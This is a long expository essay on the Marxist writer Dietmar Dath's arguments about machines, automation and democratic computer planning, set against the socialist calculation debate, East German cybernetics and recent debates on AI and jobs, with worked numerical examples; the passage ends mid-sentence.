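# Dietmar Dath on computers, planning and automation under socialism

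## Dath's work and the ideas behind the argument

Dietmar Dath, born in 1970 in Rheinfelden in south-west Germany, is a novelist, essayist and journalist. He is a Marxist with an unusually favourable view of machines. He argues that if people held the means of production (factories, tools, raw materials, networks) in common, technology could relieve them of much of their work and computers could help them plan an economy democratically. He made this case in his 2008 polemic *Maschinenwinter* ("Winter of Machines"). The title is his image for private ownership keeping the benefits of technology frozen. He uses Marx's vocabulary and joins a debate among economists that began in 1920.

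### Career and writings

Dath studied physics and literature at the University of Freiburg. According to Eulenspiegel Verlag's *Deutsche Demokratische Rechnung* (2015), a press release for one of his novels, he broke off his studies to write. He began working as a journalist in 1990. According to Mediamatic's *Dietmar Dath* (2003), his early outlets included the satirical monthly Titanic and the left-wing political monthly Konkret.

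Dath was editor-in-chief of Spex, a music and pop culture magazine, from 1998 to 2000. Those dates appear in ILB's *Dietmar Dath*, a biography from the Berlin literature festival, in documenta's *Dietmar Dath*, from the Kassel art exhibition, and in the author note to Dath's *Heute keine Konferenz*, a collection of his newspaper pieces. Vedder, in *Dietmar Dath*, an entry in a lexicon of contemporary German literature, gives the end date as 2009, which looks like a misprint because it would overlap with Dath's whole first period at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung (FAZ). Although he admires Lenin, he edited for the arts pages of the FAZ, a conservative daily, from 2001 to 2007. He then left to write books and plays, and returned in September 2011 as a film critic.

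Most of Dath's output is novels. According to *Erzählte Entblödung* (2026), the University of Mainz's notice for a reading, he has written more than twenty, most of them speculative or fantastic, the latest being *Skyrmionen* (2025). Vedder notes that Dath regards himself as a rationalist and a partisan of the Enlightenment, and that from about 2005 he tried in his books to popularise Marxist-Leninist ideas together with modern natural science. The novels are poor evidence for what he thinks about planning, however, because the characters' opinions are part of the fiction, even those of the character named Dietmar Dath whom he has repeatedly included.

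The essays are a safer guide, and he still writes them. Dath (2026) wrote *Dumm dank Dimitroff?* with Maria Wiesner for the German magazine Jacobin. The essay discusses East German antifascism and turns immediately to who owned what. Dath and Wiesner compare Alfred Hugenberg, the industrialist and press owner who backed Hitler, with Elon Musk, who owns car factories, a social media company and a space company.

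Six of Dath's non-fiction works matter most here. *Schöner rechnen* (2002) is about the future of computers. Dath published *Maschinenwinter* in 2008 and, with the chemist Barbara Kirchner, *Der Implex* in 2012, a long book on the history and idea of social progress. *Klassenkampf im Dunkeln* ("Class Struggle in the Dark", 2014) contains ten "socialist exercises" for the present. *Karl Marx. 100 Seiten* (2018) is a short introduction to Marx. *Zahlen sind Waffen* ("Numbers Are Weapons", 2021) is a book of conversations about the future with the writer Sibylle Berg.

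### A machine and its capitalist use

A small bakery with two bakers can illustrate Marx's terms. Productive forces are the labour, skills, knowledge and machines with which a society produces. In the bakery, they include the bakers' work and skill, the recipes and the oven. Relations of production concern who owns and commands the productive forces, and on what terms everyone else works with them. Here, that means who owns the oven, who decides how many loaves to bake and who keeps the takings. Living labour is the work the two bakers do this morning. Past labour is the work engineers and metalworkers did years ago to make the oven, and the bakery uses up a little of it with every batch.

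Now the owner buys a kneading machine, and the day's bread takes eight hours of living labour instead of sixteen. The machine doesn't determine how those eight hours are divided. The owner can dismiss one baker and keep the other on a full shift, but if the two bakers owned the shop together, both could go home after four hours.

Marx made this distinction in the first volume of *Capital* (1867), arguing that machinery itself shortens working time and makes work lighter, while its capitalist use lengthens the working day and makes work more intense. He thought the machine breakers of early industrial England were wrong to attack the machines, and that workers needed time and experience to learn to fight the way owners used them instead.

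Dath adopts this distinction. *Winter of Machines*, Suhrkamp's English summary of his *Maschinenwinter*, starts from the observation that humans build and use machines, and that machines do not employ each other. It then criticises the way modernising production, as in the story of the dismissed baker, brings mass dismissals when it could bring shorter hours. It also includes a joke at the machine breakers' expense: "How is one supposed to storm machines in order to acquire them?" The joke plays on the German word for a Luddite, *Maschinenstürmer*, which literally means one who storms machines.

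Dath's argument depends heavily on this distinction, which fits some machines better than others. The kneading machine would serve a boss and a cooperative equally well. This is less obvious for a supermarket till that records how many seconds the cashier spends on each item, because somebody designed it to supervise. Technology critics hold that harm comes at least partly from the design of machines, and not only from who owns them. Much of their disagreement with Dath is about how common machines like the till are.

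### The socialist calculation debate

Even if the bakers own the shop and every other workplace is common property, somebody still has to decide how much steel goes into ovens and how much into ambulances. The socialist calculation debate is about whether anyone can decide this rationally without market prices for means of production. Groos (2021), in *Distributed Planned Economies in the Age of their Technical Feasibility*, traces the debate back to the socialist Otto Neurath, who had studied the war economies of the Balkan wars. In 1919 Neurath proposed a centrally planned economy that would calculate in physical quantities and aim directly at meeting people's needs.

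The economist Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920. Suppose planners can build an oven in two ways. One design takes two tonnes of steel and 100 hours of work, and the other takes one tonne of steel, 200 kilograms of copper and 150 hours. An engineer can confirm that both ovens bake bread, but working out which costs society less requires prices, because tonnes and hours can't be added together. Mises held that such prices arise only where owners trade steel and copper with one another. Under common ownership there is a single owner and no trade, so there are no prices, and planning becomes "groping in the dark". On this view a faster calculator would not help, because the prices it needs do not exist.

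Oskar Lange and other market socialists conceded that an economy needs something that functions as prices do, but denied that private owners have to supply it. In the model Lange published in the 1930s, a planning board announces an accounting price for steel. Factory managers treat that price as given and choose their cheapest method of production. The board raises the price if they order more steel than there is and lowers it if steel piles up. Repeated often enough, this trial and error should match orders to supplies, while households go on buying bread and shoes in ordinary shops. Groos objects that Lange had taken over an assumption from neoclassical economics, the mainstream theory of the day, that perfect information is available and only the calculation remains.

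Friedrich Hayek, who had studied under Mises, attacked that assumption in a 1945 essay. He argued that the information an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly and often consists of know-how that its holders could not write down. A baker, for example, knows that the left side of the oven runs hot and that the school across the road closes on Friday. No planning board will ever learn either fact. But the baker can respond to the closure by ordering less flour, and the price of flour passes a little of that knowledge on to millers who have never heard of the school.

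Groos points out that Hayek retreated from Mises's position in one respect. Mises had declared rational planning logically impossible, whereas Hayek argued that it was impossible in practice, which leaves open whether better equipment could make it possible. In a late essay from 1967 on the computer and the market, Lange described the market as an old-fashioned, pre-electronic calculating device and said that a computer would solve the same equations in seconds. This is a good reply to the objection that the equations would take too long to solve. It is a much weaker reply to Hayek's objection that the difficulty is getting the right figures into the equations and replacing them when they change.

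The computer scientist Paul Cockshott and the economist Allin Cottrell worked the idea out in detail in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). They answer Mises directly by proposing labour time as the common unit that he said socialists could not have. Tesch (2007) explains the procedure in *Sozialismus aus dem Computer?*, a review of the German debate that followed the book's translation in 2006. Each workplace records the labour it spends on a product, and a central office adds the past labour contained in the materials and equipment. For example, a loaf might take three minutes of labour to bake, and its flour two minutes to produce. If the oven took 1,000 hours of labour to build and will bake 100,000 loaves, it adds 36 seconds to each, for a total of five minutes and 36 seconds.

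The difficulty is that the flour's two minutes depend on tractors, the tractors on steel, and the steel on machines that are themselves made of steel. No product comes first. One therefore has to write an equation for every product and solve them all together:

*v*ⱼ = *l*ⱼ + Σᵢ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ᵢ

Here *v*ⱼ is the total labour in one unit of product *j*, *l*ⱼ is the living labour needed to make it, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the amount of product *i* that the process uses up. There are as many equations as unknowns, and computers are good at solving such systems. Cockshott and Cottrell want to compute a production plan for the whole economy from the same kind of table, which records what each industry takes from every other, using a standard optimisation method called linear programming. Workers would receive credit for the hours they work and spend it on consumer goods. Planners would then adjust the plan according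 to which goods sell out and which stay on the shelves.

Tesch accepted in 2007 that computers and the internet could already handle the arithmetic, but he was less sure about labour time as the unit. Cockshott and Cottrell have to multiply an engineer's hour by 1.33 in planning to account for training, and they let the prices of scarce consumer goods rise above their labour content. Copper poses a similar problem, because a tonne may take few hours to mine and still be badly needed elsewhere. Cockshott's student Jan Philipp Dapprich has therefore suggested calculating opportunity costs, which measure what society gives up by using the copper for one purpose rather than another.

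So there is an answer to Mises, though it is contested. Hayek's objection has been harder to answer, and Groos thinks that Cockshott and Cottrell put too much faith in raw computing power and a central plan. He prefers to start from a design by the economist Daniel Saros, in which computers are used mainly for communication. People browse an online catalogue of everything on offer and rank what they need. The rankings determine how many "production points", and therefore how many resources, each workers' council receives. Each council decides for itself how to produce, so the baker can still use knowledge that only the baker has. The system can also take account of the school closure, but only if someone at the school changes the order.

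### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arno Peters, a German advocate of computer socialism, published his conversations on the subject with the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse in 2000. In the passages that Tesch quotes, Peters starts from the billions of operations a computer performs each second. He concludes that it can record people's needs and organise production to meet them, so that running the economy becomes merely a technical process handled by administrators. He also expects computers to let everybody on Earth vote directly on every question that concerns them, making parliaments and parties unnecessary. Processor speed is weak support for these conclusions. Peters merges three different claims, and Dath's position needs all of them.

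One claim is that machines can save labour. This is true whenever a machine replaces more hours of living labour than people spend building and maintaining it, no matter who owns the machine. An economist who rejects socialism altogether can accept this claim, which does not specify who gets the hours saved.

Another is that computers can calculate a plan. They need a unit of cost, up-to-date figures and a stated goal to do this, and a kneading machine supplies none of these. Some socialists point to Walmart and Amazon, which coordinate operations on the scale of a national economy by internal planning. This shows that planning on such a scale is feasible inside a company, though the workers do not vote on the plan. But both companies buy their lorries and servers at market prices, so they have never had to plan without the prices Mises said were indispensable.

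Whether people can govern a plan democratically is therefore a separate question, and Tesch considers it, more than any shortage of computing power, the unsolved problem. He argues that if the central office plans in full detail, the bakers have nothing left to decide. If it plans only in broad totals, such as tonnes of baked goods per region, the bakers regain some say, but supplies and needs no longer match once each region breaks its total down into rolls and rye bread. Tesch proposes a pyramid of planning levels, in which workplaces and municipalities make proposals within limits that the centre sets.

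Even then, the figures have to be accurate, and the people who supply them have reasons to distort them. A bakery that expects the planners to cut its request will ask for twelve sacks of flour when it needs ten, and it will understate how much bread it can bake in case the oven breaks down. Tesch writes that planners in the state socialist countries struggled with this problem to the end without finding a satisfactory solution. A vote would not solve it either, because the voters would be relying on the same distorted figures.

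## Why machines have not freed people from work

Dath (2008), in *Maschinenwinter*, asks why a society full of machines still behaves as if there were not enough to go round. The people he calls "new right-wing Darwinists" tell others that society has no use for them if they contribute too little. That sounds as though producers could barely make enough for themselves. But people built machines to end scarcity, and they could not trade with one another on such a huge scale without a surplus. Dath asks whether the machines have frozen, with icicles hanging from the robot arms, which is the image behind the book's title. He answers that the machines and the computers that control and coordinate them evidently work, so the shortage must have another cause.

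### From saved labour to poverty

Dath is writing a polemic and doesn't number his steps, but the opening chapters contain an argument with three premises:

1. Machines reduce the living labour needed to produce a given quantity of goods.
2. The owners of the machines decide what becomes of the saving. They can dismiss people, cut wages or create new jobs.
3. People depend on paid work for their income and for their place in society.

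If all three are true, saving labour impoverishes anyone who loses a job and cannot find another. Dath argues that a surplus turns into its opposite when nobody regulates production and people can consume the surplus only if they earn some owner a profit. Under common ownership, the labour saved could become free time.

An invented example, not one of Dath's, adds wages and sales to the case of the bakery's kneading machine. Ten people in a workshop each work 30 hours a week, 300 hours in all, for €20 an hour. A new machine cuts the labour needed for the same output to 240 hours a week. These figures exclude the cost of the machine.

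| | People employed | Hours each | Weekly pay each | Weekly wage bill | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 10 | 30 | €600 | €6,000 | 100% |
| Two dismissed | 8 | 30 | €600 | €4,800 | 100% |
| Shorter week, same hourly pay | 10 | 24 | €480 | €4,800 | 100% |
| Shorter week, same weekly pay | 10 | 24 | €600 | €6,000 | 100% |
| More output | 10 | 30 | €600 | €6,000 | 125% |

The machine is the same in the last four rows. A shorter week at the same hourly pay cuts all ten people's income by a fifth, so most of them would not see it as liberation. They gain free time without losing income only if hourly pay rises to €25, and then the owner saves nothing. An owner has little reason to agree to that, though ten co-owners might well choose it.

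Dath thinks even the dimmest can grasp that machines could save labour, and the laziest could take it as a promise. He writes more about the owners, who he says have the power to hire everyone hanging about in the street and then get rid of them all again. Dismissals also help an owner discipline the remaining staff and lower their wages. In a radio interview for Detlef Grumbach's 2010 review of Dath's novel *Deutschland macht dicht*, Dath described the same pressure without any new machine, when workers are told to moderate their demands or the factory will go to the Czech Republic.

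The premise about paid work explains why losing a job is worse than having time off. Dath describes the welfare state as a contract between people who use wealth to increase their wealth and people who own nothing that creates any. It meant that nobody had to face ruin alone. He says that the owners are now cancelling it, so families must look after the old and the sick again. If only those who work belong to society, and society no longer needs everyone to work, it will exclude some people, including some who are still useful but have become too expensive.

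This argument alone does not establish the case for common ownership. Suppose the ten workers own the workshop and choose a 24-hour week at full weekly pay. A rival with the same machine and eight employees has a weekly wage bill of €4,800, against their €6,000, and can undercut them. Owning one workshop is therefore not enough, because the rival has to shorten its week too. A plan for the whole economy could require that, but so could a law or a strong trade union. Private ownership makes it harder to turn saved labour into free time, but doesn't rule it out. West German metalworkers went on strike for a 35-hour week in 1984 and reached it in stages by 1995, while their factories remained privately owned.

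### Reason instead of morality

Dath complains that homes stand empty so that their owners can report losses to the tax office, and that top athletes get running shoes with built-in computers while old women with brittle bones cannot get help to pay for a safe wheelchair. He calls such a society indecent, swinish, obscene and disgusting, but says this is not his point. He considers morality a matter of luck, because people can act morally only once they have met their most important needs. He argues instead that the arrangement is unreasonable and therefore cannot work.

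This suits a writer who regards himself as a rationalist. It also directs the argument at readers who feel no pity for the poor but can still have an interest in preventing social breakdown. Dath describes a friend, a biologist, who is a socialist without feeling sorry for the poor. He says people like her are radical democrats because they know that when the majority is miserable, badly educated and without a say, society tends to slide into bloody panic at the first shortage. Only sadists enjoy that, he adds, "and even they don't for long".

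But Dath himself writes that any supervisory board in its right mind will choose the most profitable employment policy, so each firm may act sensibly while all of them together produce a result that most people would reject. This is a coherent criticism of an economic system, but it doesn't show that the system cannot work, and one of Dath's own comparisons suggests that it can. He warns that mass insecurity could bring back forms of personal dependence like those of feudalism, which he says arose from a similar crisis of property in early medieval farming. He concedes that feudalism, though dark and paralysing, was stable enough to last a very long time.

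### Cohen and full employment after the war

The Paris economist Daniel Cohen objects that automation need not destroy jobs. In Dath's summary, Cohen points to periods such as the decades after 1945 in Europe, when technical improvements led to full employment. As the table's last row shows, if customers buy 25% more of the workshop's product, the ten people are back at 300 hours and nobody has to leave.

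Dath replies that Cohen has the history right but is wrong to see a contradiction in it, because what happened is consistent with what the owners intended, expected and planned. "It is not the machines that hire or fire people," he argues. The owners hired people after the war because it suited them, and they dismiss people when that suits them.

Dath's point is a sound correction to talk of machines "taking" jobs, but it explains little because it fits every outcome. Owners had the power to hire and fire in both 1960 and 2008, so that power alone cannot explain why they used it so differently. Dath touches on the missing part of the explanation when he says, in a parenthesis, that owners may want to cut wages or may have to, for reasons of profitability. If they have to, then sales, competition and the state of the economy matter more than anyone's intentions. A Marxist can accept this,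 since Marx too thought that competition compels individual capitalists to act as they do. But Dath would then need to explain when sales will grow enough to absorb the labour that machines save.

Total hours worked equal output divided by labour productivity, which is output per hour. Hours therefore grow at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of productivity. Dath's labour-saving premise concerns only productivity, which determines how much work a loaf or a car requires. Total hours also depend on how many loaves and cars people buy and what new jobs they invent.

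Fersen (2026), in *Die Arbeit, die nicht wiederkommt* ("The Work That Won't Come Back"), describes a race between automation, which pushes people out of tasks they used to do, and new tasks, which bring labour back into production because people have an advantage over machines in doing them. Mercedes-Benz opened a new assembly hall in Sindelfingen in 2020, reported 25% higher efficiency than in its previous S-Class assembly, and announced that more than 1,500 people would work there. Germans have long found such pictures of modern factories full of people reassuring, but Fersen argues that new tasks stop making up for lost ones once machines can do the new tasks more cheaply too.

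Dath offers one figure as evidence that machines have already made many people superfluous. He writes that only half the people who live in Frankfurt, a rich city, still do regular paid work, and he attributes this broadly to machines. He names no source and no age group. If the half refers to all residents, it includes children and pensioners and is a poor measure of unemployment. In a town of 100 people with 18 children and 20 pensioners, 50 people with jobs would be half of all residents but about 81% of the 62 adults of working age. The words "only" and "still" also imply a decline, which a single figure cannot show. The figure cannot support a claim about automation, though the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it.

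### Benanav's rival explanation

The economic historian Aaron Benanav agrees with Dath that there are too few jobs but disagrees about why. In *Automatisierung und die Zukunft der Arbeit*, the German edition of his book on automation (preface dated February 2021), he attacks what he calls the automation discourse. He ascribes four claims to it: machines are already displacing workers and causing technological unemployment; this displacement shows that a largely automated society is near; automation could free humanity but threatens to become a nightmare because most people need wages to live; and only a universal basic income can therefore prevent a catastrophe. Dath's opening chapters, which predate the books Benanav criticises, contain versions of the claims about displacement and dependence on wages.

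Benanav attributes the weak demand for labour mainly to slowing economic growth, not to machines displacing workers. Labour productivity has been growing more slowly, which by itself should have increased the demand for labour, but the growth of the whole economy has slowed even more. For decades, factories worldwide have been able to make more than they can profitably sell. This overcapacity has ruined manufacturing as an engine of growth, and nothing has replaced it. Services haven't because their productivity is low and employment in them grows slowly. Benanav takes this analysis from the Marxist economist Robert Brenner, who calls the slowdown the "long downturn".

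In a hypothetical economy where output grows by 5% a year and productivity by 4%, total hours worked rise by about 1%, so there is work for more people even though machines are improving quickly. If output growth then slows to 0.5% and productivity growth to 1%, hours fall by about 0.5% a year, and jobs become scarcer even though technical progress is much slower than before.

Dath uses the term "jobless growth" for an economy that expands without creating jobs, and he mocks economists for cancelling productivity out of their statistics as if it were irrelevant. If automation were the main cause of jobless growth, productivity should be rising fast while hours fall. Benanav includes productivity in his analysis and finds that its growth has weakened. For the period Benanav covers, his explanation has better support than Dath's, which rests on the Frankfurt figure and the unemployment everyone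 could see.

Dath wrote in 2021 that digital assistants could answer questions and translate documents, but not well enough to do without human help. Such observations date quickly, so his account is less certain for the years since. His argument about overcapacity doesn't depend on these observations, but applying it to 2026 requires newer productivity figures.

Benanav's objection does little to weaken Dath's political conclusion. Benanav also wants a world in which nobody lacks what they need, and he thinks people could create it even if full automation proved impossible, by sharing the remaining work so that it no longer dominated their lives. He regards a basic income as a modest goal by comparison. The ten people in the workshop need a say over how to divide the 240 hours, not a robot that does everything. They would need that say just as much if poor sales, rather than a machine, had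 cut the hours.

### Humm's essay on artificial intelligence

Philipp Humm makes a far stronger claim about labour-saving in *KI als das Ende der Lohnarbeit?* (2026) ("AI as the End of Wage Labour?"), an essay in the September issue of the political monthly Blätter. He argues that AI realises what Marx called the "general intellect", the knowledge of a whole society turned into a productive force, and that production could therefore rise without human labour. In his view, paid work would then no longer integrate people into society or give them a share in it, and he fears that civilisation will decay unless a radical democratic reform succeeds.

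Humm does not discuss Dath's views on AI in the essay, but the two arguments can be compared. Dath's premise in 2008 was that machines reduce the need for living labour, and his argument works with a modest reduction, such as from 300 hours to 240. Humm considers a reduction towards zero. Sharing out the hours would then no longer help, because there would be hardly any to share, and everything would depend on who owns the output. Dath also says the existing system is unreasonable and so cannot work. Humm warns against describing the West as a system in its final decline, because by its own standards it works with uncanny efficiency, although it increasingly fails to turn growing output into participation through jobs.

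Employers' attempts to replace workers with AI have so far had mixed results. Reinboth (2026), in *KI klaut dir erst mal nicht den Job* ("AI Won't Steal Your Job for Now"), recalls that the Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that AI would handle two-thirds of customer service tasks and replace 700 jobs. Klarna is now hiring customer service staff again. Ford has done something similar in quality control, and IBM is creating entry-level posts of the kind it had cut. Klarna's reversal shows that it overestimated the systems it had in 2024, but it is weak evidence about what later systems can replace.

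Others on the left do not expect wage labour to end. *Frisst die Automatisierung ihre Kinder?* ("Does Automation Eat Its Children?"), in the left-wing paper analyse & kritik, uses the history of industrialisation to argue that AI need not bring mass job losses, as Cohen also does. The technology critic Jürgen Geuter (2026) argues in *»KI bedeutet am Ende mehr Arbeit«* that AI means more work in the end. Teles (2026), in *KI nimmt uns nicht die Jobs, sondern die Löhne* ("AI Takes Our Wages, Not Our Jobs"), expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys in the short run, but argues that employers will use it to devalue work and push down pay unless workers fight for public control. Dath's premise about owners would then still hold even if unemployment did not rise. The owner in the example could keep all ten people at 30 hours, sell a quarter more goods and pay less per hour because the machine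 had made their skills easier to replace.

### What the book says about planning

Dath wants to replace private ownership. In January 2009 Philipp Oehmke interviewed him for the news magazine Der Spiegel, under the headline "Schreiben, wie die Welt sein sollte" ("Writing How the World Should Be"), and asked whether he wanted to abolish capitalism entirely. Dath said that he absolutely did. He used Marx's word, socialism, for what should follow. He favours democratic production at the highest attainable level of technology, and would keep the division of labour.

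*Maschinenwinter* covers the practical questions only briefly. The book has 34 chapters, many only a page or two long. "Existenzgeld" (a German term for a basic income), "How Cold-Hearted Are Computers?" and "How to Manufacture Scarcity" are about five pages each, and "Resistance and Overcoming" is about eleven. The last chapter, "Overthrow", begins on page 130, and Suhrkamp lists the book at 130 pages.

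Basic income matters more to the argument than five pages might suggest. If the two dismissed workers received enough money to live on, they would have free time instead of poverty, even though the machine still belonged to its owner. The income would have to be generous and secure, and Dath has reason to doubt that it would last, because he thinks the owners are already cancelling an earlier bargain of this kind. But that is an argument about political power, and it does not follow from the three premises.

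Alexander v. Schwerin reviewed the book in "Wissen, Technik und Sozialismus", published in June 2009 in *Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst*, a magazine on genetic engineering. He reports that Dath calls for "democratic planning" of society, including science and technology, and quotes Dath's justification that anyone who survives while others do the planning might as well take charge. But surviving under other people's plans does not prove that millions of people can make a common one. Schwerin finds the book worth reading, though he objects to Dath's view that technology itself is innocent. He concludes that Dath cannot show how to make history with technology, although the book's cover promises this.

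Dath writes in the third chapter that in politics nothing becomes binding because one person has thought it up, however sound it may be, and that people have to act together. The new organised form of resistance "will have to be found". This is a fair reason for a solitary essayist not to draft a constitution, but a weaker one for saying so little about how planners would choose between competing uses of the same labour. The ten co-owners might vote for a 24-hour week, while the people who need their product would prefer them to work 30 hours and make a quarter more. According to Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, Dath makes human needs the measure, among them decent housing, food, education and medical care. Free time is also a need, and the list doesn't specify how much of it the ten should give up to help house other people.

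## Computers and democratic planning in his writing after 2008

In the ten years after *Maschinenwinter*, Dath returned to democratic planning in a theory of social progress, a novel about an East German mathematician and an interview about the internet.

### Possibilities that already exist

Dath and Kirchner borrowed the title of *Der Implex* (2012) from the French poet Paul Valéry, who used the word for what a person can feel, do or understand, whether or not they ever do. Dath and Kirchner use it for a possibility that existing conditions contain but that people have not yet realised.

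In an invented example, a supermarket chain's ordering system records how many loaves each branch sells, and the owners use the records to cut waste and staff. A publicly owned bakery could use the same records to decide how much to bake. This would require a change in who may use the records and for what purpose, but no new technology.

The idea repeats the main claim of 2008, that the technology exists and ownership stands in its way, but it is broader because laws, scientific methods and habits of cooperation can also contain unused possibilities. However, the ordering system could just as well produce a file on everything a customer buys. Pointing to an implex shows only that something could happen, and a separate argument is needed to show that it is likely or worth having.

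### The mathematician's notebook

In February 2015 the left-wing daily junge Welt published a supplement on robots. In her introduction, *Roboter im Anmarsch* ("Robots on the March"), Kreymann (2015) describes Dath's contribution, a short story called "Mein geliebtes Werkzeug" ("My Beloved Tool") about what work might look like in a high-tech society. Helmut Dunkhase wrote the supplement's article on what the internet and modern computers could do for socialism.

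Dath's novel *Deutsche Demokratische Rechnung* came out a month later. The title means "German Democratic Calculation", a pun on the German Democratic Republic, and *Rechnung* also means "bill". According to Eulenspiegel Verlag, the heroine, Vera Ulitz, gave up a mathematics degree and sells bread in Frankfurt. She returns to Berlin when her father dies, falls in love with a journalist and begins to study her father's theories.

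Pasternack's survey of fiction about East German science, *Von Campus- bis Industrieliteratur* (2024), quotes the passages on planning at length. The father, Otto Ulitz, supplied the mathematics for the New Economic System, the reform that party leader Walter Ulbricht introduced in 1963. Ulitz is fictional, though Pasternack suspects he is partly modeled on the economist Harry Nick.

In one scene Ulbricht notices during a meeting that the young Ulitz is reading a book about random quantities by the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. A textile manager from Dresden objects that East Germany has a planned economy, not a random one. Ulitz replies that a planned economy has to plan for chance too. If nobody may force people, their behaviour can surprise the planners. He says the planners should start by assuming that opportunities are distributed at random, then learn where this is untrue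 and where people's talents lie. He attributes the method to Thomas Bayes, the eighteenth-century English mathematician. Ulbricht likes the idea of teaching socialism to calculating machines and arithmetic to socialists.

An invented example shows how Bayes's method works. A planning office thinks that either one or three in ten households will want a new lamp, and considers both equally likely. It asks ten households, and three say yes. That result is more than four times as likely if the true share is three in ten, so the office should raise the probability of the higher demand from 50% to about 82%. It has corrected its plan without using a market price, but it has learned only what ten households say they want, not what they would give up to get it.

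Vera later finds her father's notes on the distribution of information. In them he criticises firms for seeking the largest possible allocation of resources instead of using their resources efficiently. He also thinks that concentrating information at the top delays forecasts, slows the conversion of factories and makes planners fall back on the market. One entry describes the plan as an algorithm. Vera concludes that the socialism of the 1960s already contained the beginnings of an information economy, and that East Germany could have avoided today's problems with copyright, monopolies and Google.

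These are the characters' views, not Dath's, but he also took up the subject outside fiction. In 2015 he and Thomas Gebel made a 54-minute radio feature for the Berlin broadcaster rbb, subtitled "The Story of a Broken-off Computer Revolution".

### Why East Germany's reforms ended

The real reformers took many of their ideas from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. A thermostat, for example, measures the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off accordingly. Vahrenkamp (2019) recounts in *Mathematik trifft auf Machtkalkül* ("Mathematics Meets the Calculus of Power") that the Soviet Union rejected cybernetics as decadent and Western under Stalin but adopted it after 1956. In East Germany, the philosopher Georg Klaus argued that feedback and self-regulation belonged to the foundations of Marxist philosophy. Ulbricht told the party congress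 of 1963 that cybernetics deserved special support.

The New Economic System was supposed to make planning more flexible, partly by introducing industrial prices that reflected costs. In 1963 the Council of Ministers called for a computer-based system of accounts for the whole economy. Some people on the Western left were just as hopeful about computers. Rudi Dutschke, who had grown up in East Germany and led West Berlin's rebellious students, told students in Prague in 1968 that IBM's System/360 computer had made the planned economy superior, according to a participant's memoir that Vahrenkamp cites. His listeners were astonished, because after twenty years of communism they were hoping for a market economy.

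Before the war, the area that became East Germany had about 80% of Germany's office machine industry, according to Sobeslavsky and Lehmann's history of East German computing, *Zur Geschichte von Rechentechnik und Datenverarbeitung in der DDR 1946–1968* (1996). But in 1957 the country still relied mainly on mechanical and electromechanical office machines, while Western industrial countries were already running programmable computers with transistors. The gap kept growing even after the government adopted a data processing programme in 1964. Sobeslavsky and Lehmann stress that East German scientists and firms had real successes within the limits set for them. They blame the lag on the inefficiency of the planning system, which the planners wanted to improve with computers.

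Cybernetics also met political opposition. On 30 April 1969 Kurt Hager, who was responsible for cultural policy, attacked it in a long article in the party newspaper, Neues Deutschland. Vahrenkamp writes that the attack ended the field's public influence and confined it to universities, although large organisations continued to increase their use of computers. In *Beharrliche Ignoranz* ("Persistent Ignorance"), a lecture on alternatives to capitalism, the economic historian Plumpe (2017) explains that socialist governments soon abandoned market-style reforms of this kind because firms can respond to prices only if they can make some of their own decisions, which threatened the party's control of the economy. Ulbricht lost power in 1971.

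In the novel, Ulitz insists that the New Economic System could have been corrected step by step, and complains that political leaders stopped it. Plumpe's explanation gives some support to that complaint. The growing technological gap counts against Vera's idea that East Germany could have been ahead of the West. It is still unknown whether a computerised plan would have worked, because the country never had enough good computers to try one. The episode also did not test democratic planning, because citizens never got to choose the plan's targets in a free vote.

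### The internet as public wealth

The Soviet party also planned regional computing centres with data links to a central computer. It never built the network, but an exaggerated CIA report about it caused alarm in Washington. According to Vahrenkamp, that alarm started the American research that led to the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet.

Dath discussed the same American research in an interview for Marx's 200th birthday, Göbel (2018), *Marx and the power of the internet*. He said that taxpayers' money made the internet possible through government research, especially by the US military, and that Amazon, Google and Facebook are now "scooping the cream off the top". He used Marx's distinction between use value, what a product is good for, and exchange value, what somebody can earn with it. The interviewer brought up Dath's FAZ column "What does Karl Marx say?", where he criticises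 "casual attempts at updating" Marx. Dath replied that Marx didn't think in black and white, and also looked for what was historically useful in capitalism, such as the enormous wealth it produces.

Dath had already made this complaint about owners in 2008, but he now also discussed a productive force that the public paid for and that connects people across workplaces. He said that people in Marx's time made the factory a political subject, and that there could be more political thinking today about the possibilities of "networked work".

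His point about public money weakens the companies' claim to have created this wealth alone, but it doesn't establish that the public should own them. The companies added search engines, warehouses and data centres to what the state had financed, and a government could recover its share through taxes or licence fees. Networked work also differs from economic planning, because thousands of programmers can write software together over the internet without anyone deciding how much steel the economy needs.

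Dath has also written about artificial intelligence in recent years, including a literary essay on language, text and thinking in science fiction. It remains unclear whether he thinks language models change the prospects for planning. He is in touch with people who work on planning, however. In June 2026 he was a guest on Future Histories, the podcast of Jan Groos, whose history of the calculation debate also considers designs for a planned economy. The episode, *Dietmar Dath zu narrativem Utopisieren* (2026), is about using stories to imagine a different society.

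In *Maschinenwinter* and the 2018 interview, Dath argues that a planned economy is possible and worth having, but neither contains a worked-out model of one. The notes in the novel, as Pasternack quotes them, belong to a fictional character and name some of the variables a model would need, but give no equations. A reader looking for a model would have to turn to *Der Implex*, *Klassenkampf im Dunkeln* or the interviews in *Zahlen sind Waffen*.

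### What a computer can calculate

An invented economy with two products can show what a computer contributes. Making a unit of steel takes 0.5 units of electricity, and making a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of steel. Users outside the two industries are to receive 70 units of electricity and 50 of steel.

Producing exactly 70 and 50 isn't enough, because the steelworks need 25 units of electricity and the power stations need 7 of steel. The planners raise the figures to 95 and 57, but the additional output needs inputs of its own. The next rounds give 98.5 and 59.5, then 99.75 and 59.85. The figures approach 100 and 60, which one can also find directly. If *e* is total electricity and *s* is total steel, then

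*e* = 70 + 0.5*s*

*s* = 50 + 0.1*e*

Putting the second equation into the first gives 0.95*e* = 95, so *e* is 100 and *s* is 60. For any number of products the rule is

*x*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

Here *x*ᵢ is the total output of product *i*, *d*ᵢ is the amount users are to receive, and *a*ᵢⱼ has the same meaning as in Cockshott and Cottrell's labour-time equations. Computers can solve such equations for millions of goods, particularly because most goods use only a few others directly, so most of the *a*ᵢⱼ are zero.

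The computer doesn't choose the 70 and the 50. Suppose that a unit of electricity also takes one hour of work and a unit of steel takes two. Then the planners could offer these alternatives:

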